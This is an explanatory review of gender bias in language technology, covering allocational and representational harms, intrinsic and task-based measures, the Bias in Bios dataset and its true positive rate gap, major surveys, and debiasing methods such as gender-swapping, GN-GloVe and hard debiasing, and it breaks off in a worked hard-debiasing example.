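# Reducing gender bias in language technology: what surveys, benchmark tests and studies of real use show

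## What gender bias in language systems is and how it can be measured

Gender bias in language technology is a difference in how software that handles text or speech treats or portrays people of different genders. Such software includes translation programs, search engines, tools that sort job applications, and chatbots. Most of its behaviour comes from large collections of human writing, so it picks up the writers' habits. If most of the doctors in the text are "he", the software will tend to make doctors male. Since 2016, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have proposed many ways to reduce this bias. They call this debiasing, and the term covers any change to the data, the training, the model or its output.

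A difference between men and women in a system's output is not always bias. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, and stresses that the term is normative. Someone therefore has to decide which differences do harm, and to whom. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful.

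### Two kinds of harm

Researchers commonly sort the harms using a distinction Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, made in a 2017 lecture. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. Crawford's example was a hypothetical bank whose software keeps turning down women's mortgage applications, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*.

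Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or leaves it out. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, give an example from machine translation. "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." became "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." after translation into Hungarian, which uses one pronoun for both sexes, and back into English. The program chose the English pronouns that fit a stereotype, which is a representational harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it.

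Representational harm can lead to allocational harm. Crawford cited 2013 research by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement when looking up an applicant may turn the applicant down. But this link needs evidence in each case, and researchers have tended to assume it. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 cited allocational harm as a motivation, and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. A typical paper on word embeddings mentioned the danger to job applicants but measured only the embeddings.

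### How language systems represent words and learn tasks

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A training program computes the vectors from a large body of text, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so "surgeon" is close to "doctor" and far from "gravel". A static embedding gives each word one vector regardless of the sentence, so "nurse" has the same vector in "the nurse took his pulse" and "he likes to nurse a drink". Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are well-known static embeddings. Because the vectors reflect which words appear near each other in the text, they can also reflect stereotypes. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) imagine a set of embeddings in which male words are closer to words about careers and science, and female words are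 closer to words about family.

A contextual model computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the two uses of "nurse" get different vectors. BERT, which Google released in 2018, works this way, and so do the large language models behind today's chatbots.

Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A text model usually learns to predict a missing word or the next one. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language but hasn't been trained for a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data for one task. A company that wants to sort CVs, for example, might fine-tune a base model on CVs that its staff have already labelled. Prompting needs no further training, because the user describes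 the task in ordinary words and the model responds. Chatbots go through several more rounds of training, together called post-training, before anyone prompts them.

Bias can change between training stages, and not always in the expected direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed one open model, OLMo 3, from its base version through three rounds of post-training. At each stage they had the model write short stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, and a second model then classified the gender in each story. Relative to the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first round, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the model made workers female more often than they are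 in US labour statistics. Yet the base model's pattern of which jobs were more female and which more male persisted, so an increase in female characters does not necessarily mean fewer stereotypes. The change in odds also suggests that a measurement on a base model may be a poor guide to the product that people use.

### Three levels of evidence

An intrinsic test measures bias in a model's vectors or word probabilities, without testing the model in an application. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close sets of words are to one another in the model's vectors. Intrinsic tests are easy to run because they need only the model and some lists of words.

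A task measure, which the literature calls extrinsic, records how differently a system treats men and women when it does a job. The job may be artificial, as in WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a program must work out whom a pronoun refers to. It may also be close to a commercial use, such as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' example of a hiring classifier, a program that sorts applicants into suitable and unsuitable. The classifier is unfair to women if it rejects a larger share of the qualified women than of the qualified men.

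Evidence of real-world effect is a measured difference in what happens to people who use a system or whose cases it decides. For a hiring tool, a study might compare interviews and job offers at firms with and without it. These outcomes depend on much besides the model; for example, a recruiter may overrule the ranking or never look past its first page.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, make a similar distinction for AI risks in general, separating tests of what a system can do, studies of people using it, and studies of its effect on society. Intrinsic tests and most task measures fall into the first group. They write that tests in this group can give an early indication of downstream harm but do not assess the harm itself. Most of the available evidence also comes from this group. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025),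 in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI from 257 articles. Of the 367 that concerned fairness, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. Their database search ended in August 2023, so the count leaves out more recent work on deployed systems.

The step from output to effect is harder to define for representational harm. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, treat a stereotyping sentence as the system's behaviour and the harm as its impact on the world. In their account, one such impact, reinforcing a harmful social hierarchy, happens the moment the system produces the sentence. A change in what readers believe may happen at once or later. Researchers can look for that change by measuring people, but they can't look for the reinforcement of the hierarchy that way.

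The line between intrinsic tests and extrinsic, or task-based, measures has moved as models have changed, as *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes. With static embeddings the line was clear: a test on the vectors was intrinsic, and a test on a program that used the vectors was extrinsic. Large language models predict words by design, and researchers began to call tests on those predictions intrinsic as well. Some later classed any test run before fine-tuning as intrinsic, even a question-answering test that had earlier counted as extrinsic.

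Lum and colleagues also point out that the same test can be classed as intrinsic or as a text-generation task, depending on how it is run. One version takes a fragment such as "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities that the model gives to male and to female next words, which looks intrinsic. Another has the model complete the fragment many times and counts the male and female words, which is a text-generation task. With enough completions, drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities, the two versions give the same answer.

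The choice of procedure can change the result. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) scored six open models by counting their choices and by reading their probabilities, and found that counting choices tended to show more bias. For example, a model that gives "he" a probability of 60% and always outputs its most likely word will write "he" every time, so counting its choices would show a stronger bias than reading its probabilities.

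A test that asks a system to perform a task can still be unrealistic. Lum and colleagues note that hardly anyone except a researcher would ask a chatbot to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. They call such tests "trick tests" and contrast them with evaluations based on realistic use.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most widely used task measures, and its setting is close to recruitment. It uses 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which limits the dataset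 to men and women.

The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography after removing the first sentence, which names it. In the researchers' example, the first sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse. The classifier receives only the rest, about her degree and her experience in patient support and diabetes, and should predict "nurse". The task matters commercially because recruiters look through people's websites to find out what they do, and software could do this instead.

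De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers. The simplest used only a list of which words occurred in the biography, the second averaged static embeddings, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order. To see whether gendered words affected the predictions, they removed first names and swapped words such as "she" and "he". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with the simplest classifier, 12.2% with the averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. When they deleted names and pronouns altogether, other words still carried information about gender, and the differences between men and women shrank but did not disappear.

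### The true positive rate gap

The measure that De-Arteaga and colleagues used for those differences is the true positive rate gap. The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places in it. For gender *g* and occupation *y*:

TPR(*g*, *y*) = P(predicted occupation is *y*, given that the person's gender is *g* and true occupation is *y*)

Gap(*y*) = TPR(female, *y*) − TPR(male, *y*)

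A negative gap means that the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men. The table works this through with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Women | Women recognised | Men | Men recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 64 (80%) | −20 points |
| Nurses | 80 | 68 (85%) | 20 | 13 (65%) | +20 points |

Only the separate rows show that the classifier recognises female surgeons less often than male surgeons, and male nurses less often than female nurses. Across both occupations, it recognises 80 of 100 women and 77 of 100 men, which looks nearly even, and the plain average of the two gaps is zero.

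For this reason many researchers drop the sign before averaging. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, take the absolute size of the gap in each occupation and average over all 28. This stops opposite gaps from cancelling, but the single figure no longer shows which gender loses. (Their table of the dataset lists 17,263 male nurses and 1,738 female ones, apparently because its column headings are swapped, so the original paper is the safer source for counts by gender.)

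The averaging method can greatly change the measured gap. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on a reduced version of the dataset. The overall difference between men's and women's true positive rates was 6.05 points, while the root-mean-square gap across occupations was 28.5 points. The root-mean-square method squares each gap before averaging, so large gaps count more.

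Some studies instead measure how much the distribution of predicted occupations differs between women and men. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses this measure on 16 open models, each prompted with a biography and the list of occupations. A perfect classifier would still score above zero, because the women and men in the dataset hold different jobs. The true positive rate gap avoids this problem by comparing only people in the same occupation.

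Suppose an employer used such a classifier to search the web for surgeons to recruit. In the test portion of the real dataset, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 points, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly found. The employer would miss nearly half of the female surgeons for a reason unrelated to their skill.

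Across the dataset, the smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the classifier tended to do at recognising them, with a correlation of 0.85 for the simplest classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that whenever the minority gender also has the lower true positive rate, its share among the people correctly recognised must fall below its share in the occupation. They then simulated ten rounds of selection in which only those recognised in one round entered the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking. In real labour markets, people also enter an occupation by other routes, and employers do not rely on one classifier.

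The gap is also calculated only from people who really are surgeons, so it leaves out the physicians wrongly labelled as surgeons, whom an employer would see on the same list. Identifying somebody's present job is also simpler than judging whether to hire them. Bias in Bios provides a task measure from a realistic setting, but no employer acted on the predictions. The 11.6% is therefore a calculation of what recruitment would look like, and there is no record of anyone missing a job.

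## The 2019 review by Sun and colleagues and the surveys that followed

By 2019, researchers had proposed so many debiasing methods that newcomers needed a guide. Sun and colleagues, ten computer scientists at two University of California campuses, wrote one that covers ways of detecting and reducing gender bias. Two of the ten, Jieyu Zhao and Kai-Wei Chang, had helped develop several of the debiasing methods.

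### Four kinds of representational bias

Sun and colleagues start from Crawford's distinction between allocation and representation and divide representational bias into four kinds. Denigration is the use of terms that are derogatory for cultural or historical reasons. Stereotyping reinforces existing stereotypes in society. Recognition bias is a program's inaccuracy in a recognition task. Under-representation is a disproportionately low presence of one group.

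They apply these labels to six examples and give most of them more than one. A captioning program that takes the person in a photograph for a man because there is a computer nearby shows stereotyping and recognition bias. Speech recognition that works better with male voices shows recognition bias and under-representation. Word embeddings that complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker" get all four labels.

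Sun and colleagues distinguish representational from allocational bias less clearly than Crawford did in her lecture. They write that allocation bias appears when a model performs better on data associated with the majority gender, yet they list speech recognition that works better for men as a representational bias. None of their six examples involves a job, a loan or medical care. They mention hiring once, in the introduction, noting concerns that software for filtering CVs might prefer men when applicants differ only in gender, but they cite no measurement of this.

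### Seven debiasing methods

Sun and colleagues sort methods by what the developer changes, which can be the training text, the word embeddings or the algorithm that makes the predictions. They also sort them by whether the developer has to train the model again. In their terms, "retraining" methods require this, and "inference" methods adjust an existing model or its output.

| Method | What the developer does | What changes | Type |
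|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation by gender-swapping | Adds a copy of the training text with the genders reversed | Training text | Retraining |
| Gender tagging | Marks each sentence with the gender of its speaker or writer | Training text | Retraining |
| Bias fine-tuning | Trains the model on an unbiased dataset for a related task, then on the more biased target data | Training text | Retraining |
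| Hard debiasing | Removes the gender component from the vectors of gender-neutral words | Embeddings | Inference |
| Learning gender-neutral embeddings | Trains new vectors that confine gender to certain dimensions | Embeddings | Retraining |
| Constraining predictions | Makes the output keep to set proportions, such as a ratio of men to women | Algorithm | Inference |
| Adjusting the adversarial discriminator | Trains the model against a second one that tries to detect gender | Algorithm | Retraining |

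Retraining deals with bias early, sometimes at its source, but it takes time and computing power. Inference methods adjust existing models instead. Calling hard debiasing an inference method can mislead, because although the word vectors don't need retraining, a developer who has already built a classifier on the old vectors would normally have to retrain the classifier.

Gender-swapping has the broadest support in the review. It narrowed the gap in scores between sentences that agree with occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It also reduced differences in error rates between male and female versions of the same text in abusive language detection, and did better than bias fine-tuning in a study that tried both. Gender tagging improved translations from English into French, where a speaker's gender can change the form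 of an adjective.

Sun and colleagues describe these improvements with phrases such as "significantly" and "by a wide margin", but give no figures. They explain the idea behind constraining predictions and the adversarial method without reporting how much bias either removed. The review therefore doesn't give readers enough information to choose between the methods it describes.

### Gender bias evaluation testsets

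Ordinary test data can hide gender bias. Like the training data, it often contains more references to men than to women, and many things besides gender affect a system's predictions. Sun and colleagues therefore argue for test data that isolates the effect of gender, and call such datasets "gender bias evaluation testsets".

Most of these test sets rely on gender-swapping. In most tasks a system should treat "He went to the park" and "She went to the park" alike, so a difference in its scores is a measure of bias. The review lists four sets:

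- Winogender has 720 sentences, each with an occupation, a second person and a pronoun that refers to one of them.
- WinoBias has 3,160 sentences of a similar design.
- GAP has 4,454 passages from Wikipedia in which a program must match pronouns to names.
- The Equity Evaluation Corpus has 8,640 sentences about emotions, for testing programs that rate the feeling in a text.

GAP is the only one of the four with naturally occurring text. Its compilers did not swap genders, so the passages about women may be harder or easier than those about men.

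Sun and colleagues anticipate the objection that artificial sentences do not reflect the language a system will process in real use. They reply that if people can avoid mistakes caused by gender bias, machines should avoid them too. They add that biased systems may discourage minorities from using them, which would leave developers with even less data about those groups.

The reply shows that a mistake on an artificial sentence is a real mistake, but not how often the system would make it in ordinary text, or that a system with a good score is safe to use. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) write that researchers can use these test sets to demonstrate bias in a system but not to prove that there is none. This is a serious problem for debiasing research, because researchers who debias a model hope for a low bias score, which is weaker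 evidence than a high one.

Stańczak and Augenstein point out that most datasets of natural text come from a single source, such as Wikipedia or social media, so results may not hold elsewhere. The text may also contain gender bias itself, in which case researchers cannot separate the data's bias from the model's.

### What the review concluded and asked for

Sun and colleagues concluded that existing methods were not enough to debias complete systems for many applications. Most methods treated a single part of a system, and nobody had worked out how the debiased parts would behave together. Researchers had tested most methods in only a few applications, so it was unclear whether the methods would work for other tasks or models. Some methods add noise and make the system perform worse. Swapping genders blindly, for example, turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Hand-crafted methods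 may also carry the unconscious biases of their developers, who have to decide, for instance, which word pairs to use for gender-swapping.

Sun and colleagues mainly call for standard metrics that rigorously assess gender bias in applications, though they grant that different applications may need different metrics and that researchers may have to prioritize one notion of bias over another. They also call for work on languages other than English and on non-binary genders, and for collaboration with other disciplines. Methods developed for English may not work in other languages. In Spanish, for example, a program that swaps the gender of a noun must also change the words that agree with it.

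They list limits that support a case for trials in hiring, medicine and other high-stakes settings, but they do not set out a programme of such trials. If researchers have checked a method only on pronouns and abusive tweets, an employer has no good reason to assume it works on job applications.

### Unstated harms and missing tests

Researchers cannot agree on a standard metric unless they agree on what it should measure. The 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues showed that they were far from agreeing on this. It covered 146 papers on all kinds of social bias in written text, including racial bias. The largest group, 54 papers, studied embeddings, and only eight studied machine translation. About a third of the papers gave no apparent ethical reason for their work, and many of these focused on system performance. Another 16% gave a vague reason or none.

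Far more papers tried to measure or reduce stereotyping than allocational harm. Stereotyping was a stated motivation in 50 papers, and 58 proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. This is partly because some papers mentioned job applicants but measured something else. 16% of the papers named an immediate harm such as stereotyping together with a more distant one, usually unfair filtering of CVs.

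Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to draw on work outside computer science about language and social hierarchy, to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and to involve the people whom the systems affect. They do not call for a common metric. Their worked example concerns software that rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The better papers on this subject pointed out that platforms may remove more of these tweets and that speakers may have to change how they write. A researcher who states the harm this specifically knows what to measure. Blodgett and colleagues also object that researchers who propose technical fixes assume a system should exist, when it may be better not to build it.

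Stańczak and Augenstein returned to gender a year later with a much larger collection of 304 papers. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and two conferences for work available before June 2021. The field was growing fast: the Anthology alone had 83 papers on gender bias from 2019 and 107 from 2020. They identify four shortcomings:

- Most researchers treat gender as having only two values.
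- Most work only on English or a few other languages with plentiful data.
- Most developers of new models and algorithms do not test them for bias before publishing them. BERT was one example, and GPT-3 was an exception.
- Most papers use a narrow definition of bias and lack common baselines for comparison.

Sun and colleagues had asked for work on the first two problems in 2019, so two years of rapid growth had not solved them.

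Stańczak and Augenstein also report that debiasing methods do not always work. Hard debiasing of Swedish word embeddings did not have the intended effect in the tasks researchers tried, possibly because they had included people's names in the process. Prost and colleagues found that debiasing embeddings could increase the bias of a classifier built on them. Stańczak and Augenstein conclude that anyone applying a method to a new task needs to test it there first, which may be expensive.

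### Surveys of large language models

Most methods in the 2019 review date from a time when developers trained a separate program for each task. Gallegos and colleagues surveyed methods for large language models, which one company may train and thousands of others use. They sorted the methods into four stages and 13 mechanisms. In the table, parameters are the numbers that a model learns during training.

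| Stage | What the developer changes | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | The training data, the prompt or the vectors that go into further training | Adding balanced examples; filtering or reweighting data; writing new data; changing prompts; removing the component of the vectors that carries gender |
| In-training | The training procedure | Adding or changing parts of the model; adding a fairness goal to the training objective; updating only some parameters; removing some parameters |
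| Intra-processing | The behaviour of a trained model, without further training | Changing how the model picks its next word; changing how much attention it pays to each word; attaching a separate debiasing module |
| Post-processing | The finished output | Rewriting it |

*Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same four stages. They are more useful than the earlier division into retraining and inference for deciding when to intervene, but they do not fully show who can intervene. A company that rents a chatbot over the internet can change its prompts, which belong to the first stage, and rewrite its output, which belongs to the last, but it usually cannot access the training data or the parameters.

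The three classifications differ on where some methods belong. One of the oldest methods, removing the gender component from a model's vectors, falls into a different category in each. Sun and colleagues treat word embeddings as a kind of data and put the method under data manipulation. Stańczak and Augenstein put it under changes to the algorithm. Gallegos and colleagues, who consider only its use on contextual models, put it under pre-processing. Each choice is defensible, but a method's category doesn't indicate how well it works.

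Gallegos and colleagues use the word "debiased", as earlier researchers did, for the result of applying any debiasing technique, however effective the technique was. A model described as "debiased" in this literature may therefore still be biased.

Another limitation, which Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge, is that they organise their survey by technical design rather than by the setting in which people use a system or the harm it might do. The two earlier surveys sort methods the same way. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes fairly can look up how to reweight training data, but it will find no chapter on what has worked in hospitals.

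### Disagreement over a standard measure

The request for standard metrics has had a mixed reception. Stańczak and Augenstein repeated it in 2021 and recommended using several measures together because no single one captures every form of bias. Gallegos and colleagues accept that a comprehensive benchmark would make methods easier to compare, but warn that a "universal" test tends to reflect the views of dominant groups and that developers may become complacent once their models pass it. They cite a 2022 comparison of metrics by Delobelle and colleagues, who recommended that researchers drop tests on embeddings and measure bias in a specific task.

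Seven years after the 2019 review, researchers still had no agreed way to measure bias. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten frontier models and finds that the tests detect bias but rank the models differently. A company that wants to buy the least biased model could therefore choose differently depending on which test it uses.

### Whether surveys can show that methods work

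A survey of papers is good evidence about which methods researchers have proposed, which tasks and languages they have tried, and whether they measured the harm they said they were worried about. Blodgett and colleagues could discover the neglect of allocational harm only by reading many papers together.

A survey is much weaker evidence about whether the methods work. Medical researchers can pool several trials of one drug because the trials measure similar outcomes in similar patients. In this field, researchers usually test a method on their own choice of model, data and metric, so their results often share no common outcome to pool. The choice of metric can also make a method look better than it is. According to Gallegos and colleagues, different metrics can lead to contradictory conclusions, yet researchers often claim to have debiased a model if any one metric shows a decrease in bias.

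Gallegos and colleagues limited their search to work that proposes a new metric, dataset or technique. This suits a catalogue of methods, but it favours researchers' reports on their own work over independent checks, although the survey does include some of those checks in its discussions of limitations. The number of papers on a method also does not show how well it works. In Stańczak and Augenstein's table of mitigation research, 22 of the 39 entries concern either data augmentation or the removal of a gender component from vectors, but these approaches may have been popular because they were easy to apply.

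To find out which method works best, researchers have to run several on the same models and score them with the same tests. Gallegos and colleagues found very few studies of this kind. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy had carried out one in 2021, which they called an empirical survey. *Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (Kiashemshaki, Jalili Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) combines a literature review with its own simulated test of debiasing strategies. Experiments like these can rank methods on a given test, but the ranking is only as informative as the test, and a simulation does not involve real applicants or patients.

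## How the debiasing methods work

Developers can reduce gender bias in a model during or after training. Sun and colleagues use this difference to divide debiasing methods into retraining and inference methods. The division still fits most methods fairly well, although some of the newest combine the two.

### Gender-swapping

Gender-swapping changes the training text so that men and women appear equally often in the same situations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* for programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. These programs learned from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated documents in which over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun are male. Mentions of men are also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title, so a program could learn that "he" is the safer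 guess whenever a job title is nearby.

The procedure has four steps:

1. A name-finding program replaces every name with a code, and uses the same code each time the name recurs in a document.
2. Crowd workers rewrite gendered phrases to refer to the other gender. The researchers compare the two versions to build a dictionary of swaps, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father".
3. A program applies the dictionary to the whole text. "Her" can become either "him" or "his", so the program first checks its part of speech.
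4. The developer trains the model on the original and the swapped text together, with codes in place of names in both.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2", with codes replacing the names and the gendered words swapped. The model also trains on the unswapped version, "E1 likes her mother E2". Without the codes, the swapped sentence would pair a woman's name with "his". In the combined text, each occupation appears equally often with each gender, but the other clues to who did what remain.

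Compiling the dictionary takes human work, especially for a large or varied text, and doubling the text slows training. When a swap fails, it typically produces a nonsensical sentence such as "he gave birth". In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) add that dictionary swaps can be ungrammatical and miss every word not in the dictionary. They trained a model to write the swapped sentences instead.

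Names have caused particular trouble. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), which uses the name counterfactual data augmentation, offers a version without codes. It leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person, so that a passage about Elizabeth, "she" and "queen" does not become one about Elizabeth, "he" and "king". In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues object that this can make bias worse. If a text introduces Tom and then says that he is a powerful executive, the program leaves "he" unchanged, so the link between "he" and "executive" appears twice in the doubled text.

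Their solution is to swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent first names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly tied to one gender. Pairing by frequency alone could match "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use, while pairing by gender alone could match "James" with the much rarer "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear mostly in sentences that were originally about men, and the model could treat it as a male name.

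Hall Maudslay and colleagues also chose not to double the text. For each document, their program either swaps the gendered words or leaves them unchanged, with equal probability, and keeps only the resulting version. This avoids a statistical oddity of doubled text, in which almost every word occurs an even number of times.

Developers rarely retrain a pre-trained model from scratch. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) gave existing models an extra round of pre-training on Wikipedia sentences with the gendered words swapped. This extra training can weaken a model's general language ability. According to *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026), one major reason is that the swapped sentences differ from the text the model first learned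 from.

Parihar and colleagues therefore have a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then use the small model they want to debias to filter the results. They generate several rephrasings of each sentence, group those that mean the same, and calculate how uncertain the small model is about the meaning. They discard the most uncertain sentences, for example the top 30%, and fine-tune the small model on the rest. The filter selects only for clarity, so it could still let through a clear sentence containing a stereotype that the larger model added.

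All these versions are retraining methods in the 2019 classification, because the developer changes the text and then trains on it.

### Gender tags and less biased starting data

Gender tags add gender information where a system needs it. In French, a happy man is "heureux" and a happy woman is "heureuse", but the English sentence "I'm happy" does not show which to use. Male speakers dominate the training data for translation, so a model tends to produce the masculine form.

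The developer starts every training sentence with a tag giving the speaker's gender, as in Sun and colleagues' example, "MALE I'm happy". The model learns which French endings go with each tag, so a user who supplies the tag should get the right form. The developer must know the speaker's gender for every training sentence and may have to redesign the model to process the tags.

The review lists tagging as a retraining method, but Stańczak and Augenstein describe a variant that needs no retraining. It adds a phrase such as "She said:" to the sentence when translating. They note that such methods do not in themselves remove gender bias from the system. Without a tag or phrase, a model may well return to the masculine form.

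Bias fine-tuning, as the review calls it, is useful when the only data for a task is biased but less biased data exists for a similar task. The developer trains the model first on the less biased data and then on the target data. In the review's example, researchers trained a program to recognise sexist tweets, first on a collection of abusive tweets with little gender bias and then on a more biased collection of sexist tweets. The hope is that the model learns its basic patterns from the more balanced data and only adjusts them later.

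This is another retraining method that works through the training text. The difficulty is finding a dataset for the first round that is both less biased and close enough to the task. Sun and colleagues suspect that the first round didn't help much because abusive tweets and sexist tweets were too different. In the second round, nothing prevents the model from learning whatever bias the target data contains.

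### Gender-neutral embeddings

A developer training new word embeddings can try to isolate gender from the start. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced GN-GloVe, which adapts the training of GloVe, a common type of static embedding. GN-GloVe reserves one number in each word's vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the others.

Training an embedding means adjusting the vectors until a quantity called the objective is as small as possible. The GN-GloVe objective has three parts:

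*J* = *J*(GloVe) + λ₁ *J*(gender) + λ₂ *J*(neutral)

The first part is the ordinary GloVe objective, which makes the vectors reflect how often words occur near each other. The second part shrinks as the reserved numbers of words that are male by definition, such as "father", move away from those of words that are female by definition, such as "mother". The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the second and third parts count, and the researchers set both to 0.8.

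The third part applies to words that are neutral by definition, such as "doctor":

*J*(neutral) = the sum, over all neutral words, of (*v* · *a*)²

Here *a* is the word's vector without the reserved number, and *v* is the average difference between male words and their female counterparts in those coordinates. The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, which gives zero when the vectors are at right angles. If *v* is (1, 0) and *a* for "doctor" is (0.3, 0.9), the product is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09, so training pushes the first coordinate of "doctor" towards zero. The program recalculates *v* at the start of each pass through the text.

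The number reserved for gender can still carry stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues found that it leaned towards different genders for "housekeeper" and "doctor", even though both words are neutral by definition. Developers can delete the number before using the vectors, but if they keep it, the stereotype remains in their program's input.

GN-GloVe needs lists of gendered words and a full training run. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out that it cannot repair existing embeddings, and *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) describes training new ones on a large body of text as difficult and expensive. GN-GloVe is therefore a retraining method, although it changes the embeddings and not the training text.

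### Adversarial training and dropout

Adversarial training uses two models. The first performs the task, and the second, called the discriminator or adversary, learns to predict a person's gender from the first model's output. The developer trains both together, and the first model scores best when it performs its task well and the adversary predicts gender poorly.

In a program that reads CVs and scores the applicants, for example, the adversary tries to tell from the scores which applicants are women. If it can, training changes the scoring model to make the guess harder. The scoring model then has to rely on evidence that predicts the right score without revealing gender. Sun and colleagues, who use a program that completes analogies as their example, note that the approach could work with any model that learns by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters in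 small steps.

The developer has to train a second model, the adversary, and balance the first model's performance on its task against hiding gender. If the penalty for revealing gender is too strong, the first model may discard information that the task needs, and if it is too weak, gender remains easy to guess. Even if the adversary cannot detect gender, a stronger one might. The review classifies this as a retraining method that changes the algorithm.

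Dropout is a much simpler change to training. The 2019 review does not include it, but by the review's criterion it would be a retraining method. It switches off a random set of a network's internal values at each training step, and developers normally use it to stop a model from memorising its data. Meade and colleagues describe how earlier researchers raised the dropout rate in BERT and a related model during an extra round of pre-training. Those researchers suggested that the interruptions keep the model from forming unwanted associations between words. Dropout needs no list of gendered words, but it isn't aimed at gender and may interrupt useful associations as easily as harmful ones.

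### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing changes word embeddings after they have been trained. Its 2015 predecessor removed the gender component from every word. Sun and colleagues report that, as a side effect, "he" rose from 1,826th to 6th among the words closest to "she". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wanted to keep such distinctions, so they removed gender only from words that should be neutral. Their method has three steps.

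**Finding the gender direction.** The researchers took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "daughter" and "son". They subtracted each pair's average from its two vectors, which left mainly the difference between the words. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the results varied most. This is the gender direction, *g*, which has length 1. Using only one pair would be less reliable because words have other uses, such as "man" in "man the station".

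**Neutralising.** For every neutral word *w*, a program calculates the part of the vector that lies along *g*, subtracts it, and stretches the remainder back to length 1:

*p* = (*w* · *g*) *g*

new *w* = (*w* − *p*) / |*w* − *p*|

**Equalising.** Some pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", should differ in gender and nothing else. For a pair *x* and *y*, with *x* on the female side of *y*, the program averages the two vectors and removes the average's gender component. It then places the words at equal distances on either side:

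*m* = (*x* + *y*) / 2

*n* = *m* − (*m* · *g*) *g*

new *x* = *n* + √(1 − |*n*|²) *g*

new *y* = *n* − √(1 − |*n*|²) *g*

Suppose each word's vector has two numbers and *g* is (1, 0), so that the first number is the gender component and positive means female. The neutral word "babysit" starts at (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting its gender component of 0.6 leaves (0, 0.8), and stretching this to length 1 gives (0, 1).

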